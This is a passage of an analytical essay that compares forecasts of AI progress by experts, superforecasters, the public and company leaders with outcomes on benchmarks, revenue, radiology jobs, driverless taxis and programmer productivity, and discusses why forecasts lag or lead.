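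Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the error. Some respondents thought the tasks were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second group was also forecasting what companies would disclose, and knowing how the models work is little help in predicting that.

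About a third of the participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it. These participants were far better calibrated than the British experts who forecast COVID-19, perhaps partly because benchmark scores can't exceed 100% and usually don't fall, which rules out many outcomes.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher forecasts than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but chance could easily explain the difference. A year of benchmark results is therefore weak evidence of whose long-range view is right. Two people can also expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder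 of the AI company Mechanize, who expects it to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

#### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects outside benchmarks. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (roughly, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve). Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

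Part of this error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. That figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that growth to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because forecasters did not foresee that revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

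The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved "yes". The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

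Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. People who follow AI closely may find it hard to imagine how little others think about it.

### LEAP's three groups

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, reaches more prominent people than AI Digest did, and experts, superforecasters and the public all answer the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute listed roughly 4,000 heavily cited computer scientists, leading economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. About 7% of them took part, and participants could recommend others.

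About 28% of the people who agreed to take part had ties to the effective altruism movement, twice the share among invitees, and 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of invitees. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to responses from groups underrepresented among participants, and found that this barely changed the results.

The panel includes 339 experts, 60 superforecasters recruited through Good Judgment, and members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions with written resolution rules. For most quantities, panelists give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile. Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and the public $8, and accurate forecasts can earn prizes. Although superforecasters are paid less than experts, the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes on a survey, twice as long as the median expert and three times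 as long as the median member of the public. Any difference in accuracy between the groups may therefore partly reflect effort.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
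| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Year AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Unresolved |

#### FrontierMath

All three groups made their FrontierMath forecasts in the summer of 2025. The experts' error for the end of 2025 was unremarkable, because the result fell just inside the median expert's range, which had an upper end of 41.3%. Their longer-term forecasts were far less accurate. Todd reports a result of 94% for September 2026, which is higher than the 93% that the median expert gave as the 75th percentile for 2030.

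The corrections to FrontierMath complicate this result, since the forecasts were for the original version. If every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 58%, and the experts' forecast of 75% would have been impossible. Even before the corrections, AI was ahead of the forecasts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50%, close to the experts' forecast for the end of 2027 and equal to the public's for 2030. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of it, which might have helped its model, but the model solved 42% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have and 52% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

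AI Digest's respondents answered the same question about the end of 2025 roughly half a year before the LEAP experts, yet their median forecast was much closer to the actual score, at 40% against 31%. But AI Digest gave OpenAI's own figure for o3, about 25%, as the starting score, whereas LEAP gave the best score from Epoch AI's tests, 19%. The AI Digest median added 16 points to its starting score and the LEAP experts' median added 12, so much of the junior respondents' apparent advantage over the eminent experts came from the higher starting score.

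#### Programming and mathematics

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. According to Todd, the best score by the end of 2025 was 53%.

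A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that this section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and with many models taking the test, one of them might well do so by chance. The same model would score 53%, or eight out of 15, less than one time in a thousand. The experts were clearly too pessimistic, but scores from such a short test are too imprecise to show by how many years.

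In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models (Binder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

If LEAP's experts thought the chance was the same each year, their median forecast of 20% implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. The forecasts of the researchers ESPAI surveyed in December 2024 had implied roughly the same chance. LEAP's experts disagreed widely, though, and a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, which the median doesn't show.

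Revenue also grew faster than the panel forecast. According to Todd, superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July.

#### The superforecasters overtake the experts

METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it would take a skilled person. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of the longest tasks it completes at a given success rate. The time horizon at 80% success had reached 3.1 hours by May 2026, about what all three LEAP groups expected for the end of the year.

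A trend line would have done better. In spring 2025 AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* put the 80% time horizon at 15 minutes and its doubling time at 4.5 months, which gives about six hours by the end of 2026. The time horizon doubled about every four months between then and METR's May 2026 result, yet the experts' and superforecasters' medians implied that it would double only about every seven months for the rest of 2026. Todd, who is also on the panel, forecast six hours. People who follow the subject closely can also underestimate progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how its author forecast the 50% time horizon in January and found the forecast clearly too low by early March.

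The groups differed much more about when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts in the 2022 XPT, and slightly slower progress in LEAP's first surveys. By spring 2026, they expected AI to reach this milestone sooner than experts did, and AGI to arrive a few years sooner.

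The eight-hour forecasts also fit poorly with the same panelists' forecasts for 2026. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings. The median expert allowed more than three years for this, although the previous one and a quarter doublings had taken about five months. Unless they expected AI progress to slow abruptly, many experts seem to have picked a plausible-sounding year without checking it against their 2026 forecasts.

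The superforecasters may have overtaken the experts because they changed their minds more. Panelists twice rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where the top level, 10, is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The superforecasters had more catching up to do because they started below the experts, and their average was still slightly lower in spring 2026.

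Superforecasters may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve in their own field. In a LEAP survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), they expected AI to overtake them on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, in 2028, the earliest date any group gave. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had matched them.

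Critics doubt that the test measures forecasting skill. On many questions the AI systems receive a prediction market's current price, so a system can do well by copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has ruled this out for the leading systems, though the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the market prices. The same objection therefore applies to the superforecasters' median, which AI has matched.

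### A virology result that had already arrived

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and biology experts when AI would reach a particular level on a virology test. Both groups predicted it would take years, but AI models had already reached that level.

This error came from not knowing what AI could already do, and better forecasting technique would not have prevented it. A biologist can know a great deal about viruses without having tried the latest language model on a difficult laboratory problem, and an AI engineer may know the model's scores but not whether they matter in a laboratory. A question that spans two fields needs people who know both, or a briefing for each group on what the other knows. The superforecasters lacked both kinds of expertise, but they could have looked up the test results.

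AI Digest's respondents made a related mistake when they gave OpenAI's rating for biological and similar weapons only a 30% chance of rising. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents explained why the first would be difficult, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models could help novices much, which was enough to make their forecast too low.

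### AI 2027 and the company leaders

Some forecasters expected more than AI delivered. The best known of them wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the same forecasters, compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

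They measured the pace of AI progress relative to the scenario, so 100% means AI is on schedule and 50% means it is advancing half as fast. At 65%, something that takes 13 months in the scenario takes 20 months in reality.

In February 2026 their overall estimate for the numerical predictions was about 65%, and by July newer data had raised it to about 75%. The estimate depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by subject first gave 58–66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. AI was behind schedule by either method. They prefer the lower figures, which make their own scenario look worse, so the choice is unlikely to be self-serving.

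The scenario was most clearly too optimistic about progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. AI Digest's respondents had also been too optimistic about this benchmark. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than the scenario predicted.

Even people who expected superintelligence within three years underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The gap was much larger by September 2026, when Todd notes that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, whereas the scenario had the leading company at $38 billion.

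The forecast's grade for time horizons depends on which of its curves is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecast's model, but at 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 could see only the published graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the forecast as people received it.

A pace below 100% doesn't mean the authors' forecasts were biased. The scenario described the single course of events they thought most likely, and several of them expected the major milestones to take longer on average. Similarly, a person may think Tuesday is the most likely day for a parcel to arrive and still think it will probably come later.

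The leaders of AI companies have also made bold predictions, several of which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* collects.

| Leader | Date | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will surpass the intelligence of any single human | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
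| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI will probably exist | January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities, "maybe" | 2030 to 2035 |

Only Musk's deadline has fully passed, and on any ordinary reading AI missed it. Several months later, in April 2026, AI could reliably complete only software tasks that take a person up to about an hour and a half. Amodei's prediction has another year to run. In March 2025 Anthropic also told the US government that by 2027 AI would match the intellect of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics, biology and engineering. Now that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved in three months, that looks much more reasonable for mathematics than it did when LEAP's experts made their forecasts. This progress doesn't settle the claim for biology or engineering, where many ideas must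 be tested in physical experiments.

These claims are hard to score. Only Musk's includes a probability that a Brier score could use, a chance of about 100% that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. The wording is also loose enough for the speaker and a critic to disagree about the result. One LEAP expert called Amodei's forecast that AI would do 90% of American coding within six months "a fantastic dud", but the verdict depends on whether a listener thinks Amodei meant code across the whole country or at one AI company, which would have been much easier to fulfil.

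### Were the company leaders closest?

In October 2026 Todd ranked the groups by the accuracy of their forecasts over the previous 18 months. He put company leaders first, though they had slightly overestimated the pace of progress. AI experts came next and had underestimated it, while superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. As a rule, he assumed that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months would take six to 18 months.

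Under that rule, the leaders' forecasts are less accurate than they first appear. Something promised in six months could take 18, which is three times as long. If the same proportion held for longer forecasts, AGI promised in four years could take 12. Forecasts that may be accurate or may be too short by up to a factor of three aren't much use to someone planning for a particular year.

The leaders also didn't answer LEAP's questions, so nobody can compare their accuracy directly with the experts'. They speak often and in general terms, and a writer can choose which remarks to grade after the results are known. For example, Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's advances in mathematics. A fair comparison would also count the leaders' forgotten predictions, as it would for the novelists who wrote about atomic power.

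As in the XPT, most of the results behind the ranking depend on a single trend, how quickly language models improved. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up after 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. Many of his own early forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new. If progress had returned to the old rate, the company leaders would probably have ranked last. Being right about this one acceleration is therefore little evidence that a forecaster would recognise the next slowdown.

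Todd isn't a neutral judge. He joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, so he was scoring people he was competing with, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A finding that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports that argument. But he reports his own failures, including giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. He also seems to have made at least one slip, dating one of his FrontierMath forecasts to the end of 2026 when LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030.

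LEAP's data support his ranking of the public below experts better than his ranking of superforecasters below experts. Of 68 forecasts in the first three surveys, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% and more in 21%. Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath and for time horizons at the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected faster progress on eight-hour tasks. The XPT does support ranking superforecasters below experts, but its forecasts date from 2022, well before the period he covers.

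Todd also overlooks some results that don't fit his claim that almost everyone underestimated AI. AI Digest's respondents were about right on two benchmarks and too optimistic on a third. Most of LEAP's panelists underestimated the share of work that AI would assist with by the end of 2025, but they overestimated how fast that share would grow. Todd reports that they expected 4%, and the figure was 5.7%. LEAP had told them that the share in late 2024 was 2%, which a later version of the underlying study raised to 4.1%. They had therefore predicted that the share would double, when it grew by about 40%.

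## Forecasts of AI in use: hospitals, roads and offices

Since late 2024, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would score on tests. But several well-known forecasts overestimated its effects on hospitals, taxis and software teams, and some came from people who understood the technology very well.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would interpret medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

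The ten years in Hinton's forecast have passed, and the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. A doctor who began the five or six years of specialist training in 2016, despite Hinton's forecast, would have finished during a shortage of radiologists.

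Hinton's advice combined a forecast about AI with an assumption about hospitals. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, thinks Hinton's expertise covered the forecast that AI would take over reading scans. But how many radiologists to train also depends on many things Hinton didn't specialise in.

Hinton's forecast about reading scans came partly true. In 2017 the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of them look for one condition in one type of scan, and a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. In 2025 Hinton said he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, but had been right about the general direction (The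 Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). The head of New York City's public hospitals claims that AI could already replace many radiologists, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this.

The assumption about hospitals failed largely because of radiologists' other duties, rising caseloads, and payment and insurance rules. In a 2012 study that Mousa cites, staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work, a hospital would need 64% as many radiologists. But caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and if the rest of the work grew at the same rate, the hospital would need 80% as many. (One of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, which would make them easier to replace.) The public insurers Medicare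 and Medicaid also pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

Radiology's switch from film to digital images was a useful precedent for people who knew the field's history. Within a year of the switch at Vancouver General Hospital, its radiologists became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans, and none lost their jobs. Across the United States, scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as faster results gave doctors more reasons to order them.

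Radiologists' own expectations were closer to what happened. *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019) reports a late-2018 survey that asked members of the European Society of Radiology about the next five to ten years. About 32% expected AI to increase job opportunities, 23% expected it to reduce them, and the rest expected no effect. Only 2.8% of the members replied, and they had an obvious interest in the answer. They were mostly predicting European jobs, whereas the employment figures above are American.

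Radiologists who knew more about AI expected more disruption. In *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists*, only 3% expected AI to replace them fully, but 47% expected partial replacement, and the odds of expecting partial replacement were about four times as high among those with advanced knowledge of AI. European radiologists have also become more pessimistic despite the strong job market. In the 2024 survey *Impact of AI on radiology*, 28% expected fewer jobs and 20% expected more. The pessimists could still be right, but US government statisticians project that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations (CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

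### Self-driving cars

Companies promised driverless taxis years too early, but a leading sceptic expected them too late.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | August 2016 | Driverless cars in large-scale ride-hailing in 2021 | No such service; the company developing Ford's software closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost all rides in 2021 had a human driver |
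| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | January 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |

Brooks, a former head of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, was right to doubt the companies' dates. But Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, beat his own predicted date by about eight years. Brooks and many of the engineers behind the companies' promises were domain experts in robotics, so this was largely a dispute among experts.

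By February 2026 Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, up from about 150,000 in October 2024. That is still a small part of the market. Driverless cars made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

The median expert on LEAP's panel predicted that the share would be 7.3% in 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, predicted 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The share would have to triple every year from late 2024 to late 2027 to reach the experts' figure, and double every year to reach Mayland's. Waymo's rides have slightly more than doubled each year, so Mayland's forecast looks better so far, though this evidence comes from only one superforecaster and one company.

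Mayland suspects that the experts expected driverless taxis to spread as fast as AI was improving. He gave more weight to the need to build cars, raise money and satisfy regulators in one city after another. He thought he might be wrong if an accident provoked a political backlash, or if Tesla found a way to turn many cars already on the road into robotaxis at once.

### A trial with sixteen programmers

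In 2025 the testing group METR asked experts to predict the result of an experiment on existing AI tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks between February and June. They worked on large public software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task.

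| Source | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The economists expected a task that took 100 minutes without AI to take 61 minutes with it, but it took about 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few programmers, and the 95% range runs from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown is far from every group's average forecast. The experts also had a reason to think carefully, because METR offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer.

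Earlier experiments may have misled the experts. Two had found time savings of 56% and 21%, and the midpoint, 38.5%, is almost exactly what both groups predicted, though that could be a coincidence. One of those experiments used a small, self-contained exercise of a kind AI handles well. The programmers in METR's trial knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its work.

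The programmers were the least wrong, and they could tell which tasks suited AI. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the biggest savings. But using the tools barely changed their view of the overall effect. Experience alone does little to correct the error, because a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other kinds of programming or to later AI models. METR's newer evidence suggests that AI now saves time, though the amount is uncertain. For a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers, including ten from the first. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. The true savings were probably larger, because 30–50% of the programmers held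 back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

People's own estimates are much higher. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted in early 2026, the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The trial involved different people doing different work, and it measured speed rather than value. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

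METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Anthropic's Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6. This design avoids the problem of programmers who refuse to work without AI, but it can't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

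METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic itself. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

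A 38% time saving means working about 1.6 times as fast. Many programmers may well have reached that speed by late 2026, though no trial has confirmed it. If they did, the machine-learning experts' forecast was roughly a year too early.

### Growth and jobs

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' output or employment. Where firms used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision, so work piled up at the review stage.

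Economists expect delays like this across the whole economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast how they expected the US economy to develop, and how it would develop if AI progress were "rapid", with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts.

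| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
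| The same, with rapid AI progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The groups' growth forecasts barely differ for this decade but diverge for the 2040s, especially if AI progress is rapid. In that case, AI experts expect the fastest growth and economists the slowest. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. The economists' most common reason for expecting only modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity.

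People within each group disagreed more than the groups did with each other. They also disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would exist. A small pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found something similar. Eight experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When they assumed that AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But the experts' median forecast was above 18% for every extreme effect on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed much faster AI progress.

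None of the forecasts in the Chicago paper has resolved, because the earliest concern the end of the decade, but its respondents' short-run expectations can be roughly checked. US growth averaged 2.4% over the five years to 2025, so respondents who forecast 2.5% can't have expected AI to transform output by 2026. They have been right so far, and the studies that Karger and colleagues review found no clear effect on the economy as a whole. One found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, but a Danish study found a similar fall that was unrelated to whether employers had adopted AI. Even the revenue of AI companies, which has grown much faster than forecast, is tiny compared with the US economy.

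This forecast was easy to get right, since assuming no change would have worked equally well and respondents could already see most of the evidence. The economist Daron Acemoglu deserves more credit for estimating in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. It is too early to judge the boldest opposing forecast. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

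The share of adults working or seeking work had already fallen from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62.0% in February 2026, the level that superforecasters and the public predicted for 2030. If the decline continues, the economists' forecast of 61.0% will be closer. That would be weak evidence of their understanding of AI, because the share was expected to fall anyway as the population ages.

The survey's economists may also be unusually interested in AI. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and nearly all the economists worked on AI, growth or technology. Their growth forecast for 2025–2029 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts in the paper.

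### Experts in one field, laypeople in the other

Forecasting a new use of AI takes knowledge of both the AI and the field it enters, and few people have both. Hinton was an expert on image recognition but a layperson on how hospitals are staffed and paid. Most radiologists know how hospitals work but are laypeople on AI. They can make the opposite mistake to Hinton's and underestimate AI, as the biologists did on the virology test.

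An AI specialist can be right about the technology and wrong about its use, because use also depends on regulators and insurers, whose decisions the specialist's knowledge doesn't help to predict. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI will read scans better than doctors by a certain date. If it does, there is a 50% chance that regulators will let it work alone, and if they do, there is a 50% chance that insurers will cover it. The chance that hospitals can use it without a doctor is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%.

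METR's trial fits this explanation less well. The programmers knew their trade well and nearly all had used AI before, yet they too expected a speed-up. Machine-learning experts usually write software themselves, but their forecast was no better than the economists'. Nobody had measured AI's effect on the programmers' speed, and combining the groups would not have supplied that measurement.

These three cases show that expertise in AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts of its use, but they can't establish how often people in the affected trade do better, partly because writers tend to remember failures like Hinton's. AI use can also spread quickly where the obstacles are small. Mousa notes that machines already make 94% of content-moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

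A better test would ask AI experts and people who work in the field where the AI is used the same questions before the outcome is known. LEAP's question about driverless taxis comes close, but its panel has no separate group of taxi operators or city transport officials.

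## Why expert communities lag or lead

Specialists underestimated how fast solar power, wind power and AI in mathematics would advance, but expected hydrogen, air capture and robots that fold laundry too early. A general bias towards caution or optimism can't explain both kinds of error. Expert forecasts also don't always show a clear bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

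Researchers have tested few of the possible causes directly. Much of the evidence comes from forecasters' written explanations of their forecasts, and LEAP collected 1.7 million words of these explanations in its first three surveys. But people may choose a number by instinct and justify it afterwards. Armstrong cites research showing that experts often don't know how they reach their judgments.

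### Judging a task by how hard it feels

People may forecast when AI will solve a problem by imagining how hard they would find it themselves. This can mislead them, because computers do well at some things people find very hard, such as long calculations, and badly at things people find easy, such as picking up a towel. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Forecasters who overlook it will probably predict that AI will master difficult mathematics later than it actually does, and household chores sooner.

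The 2016 survey fits this pattern well. Researchers' forecasts were 25 years too late for the Putnam mathematics competition and too early for laundry and Angry Birds. This explanation accounts for errors in both directions more easily than the others in this section.

LEAP's panelists also wrote about difficulty when they forecast whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that those who gave low probabilities argued that such problems need deep new concepts and can take up a whole career. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025, 15 months before OpenAI solved one of the problems, that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them.

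Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who works on LEAP, tried to correct for this bias. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that a problem he finds extremely hard might be fairly easy for a machine, and gave a 40% chance of success by 2030, twice the panel's median.

A low forecast on this question could, however, reflect the prize rules rather than doubt about AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so Mayland gave only a 2% chance by 2027. The median expert gave 10%, which suggests that many experts hadn't taken the rule into account. OpenAI's solution came too late to meet the rule by 2027, so forecasters who gave low odds for that date will score well whether they doubted AI or had read the rules carefully.

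People don't always exaggerate the difficulty of their own work. As a group, superforecasters expected AI to overtake them sooner than experts or the public did, though one superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment thought the last step to matching them would be "brutally hard for AI".

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on AI forecasts. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning forecasters to see either sample problems from a benchmark or a graph of past scores. If difficulty drives the forecasts, those who see the problems should expect slower progress.

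### Straight lines and S-curves

Another possible cause is that people extend exponential growth in a straight line. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a series of numbers that grew exponentially. Most answers were far too low.

Todd, who graded the recent AI forecasts, made a version of this mistake. He writes that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees the first rise as only a two-point gain will expect another two points.

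A score can't double forever, because it can't exceed 100%. Benchmark scores therefore tend to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, this quantity rises by the same amount each year:

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the score as a fraction of the maximum. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. The three ways of continuing the trend give very different forecasts:

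| Time after reaching 4% | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 18 months | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 30 months | 14% | 128% (impossible) | 60% |

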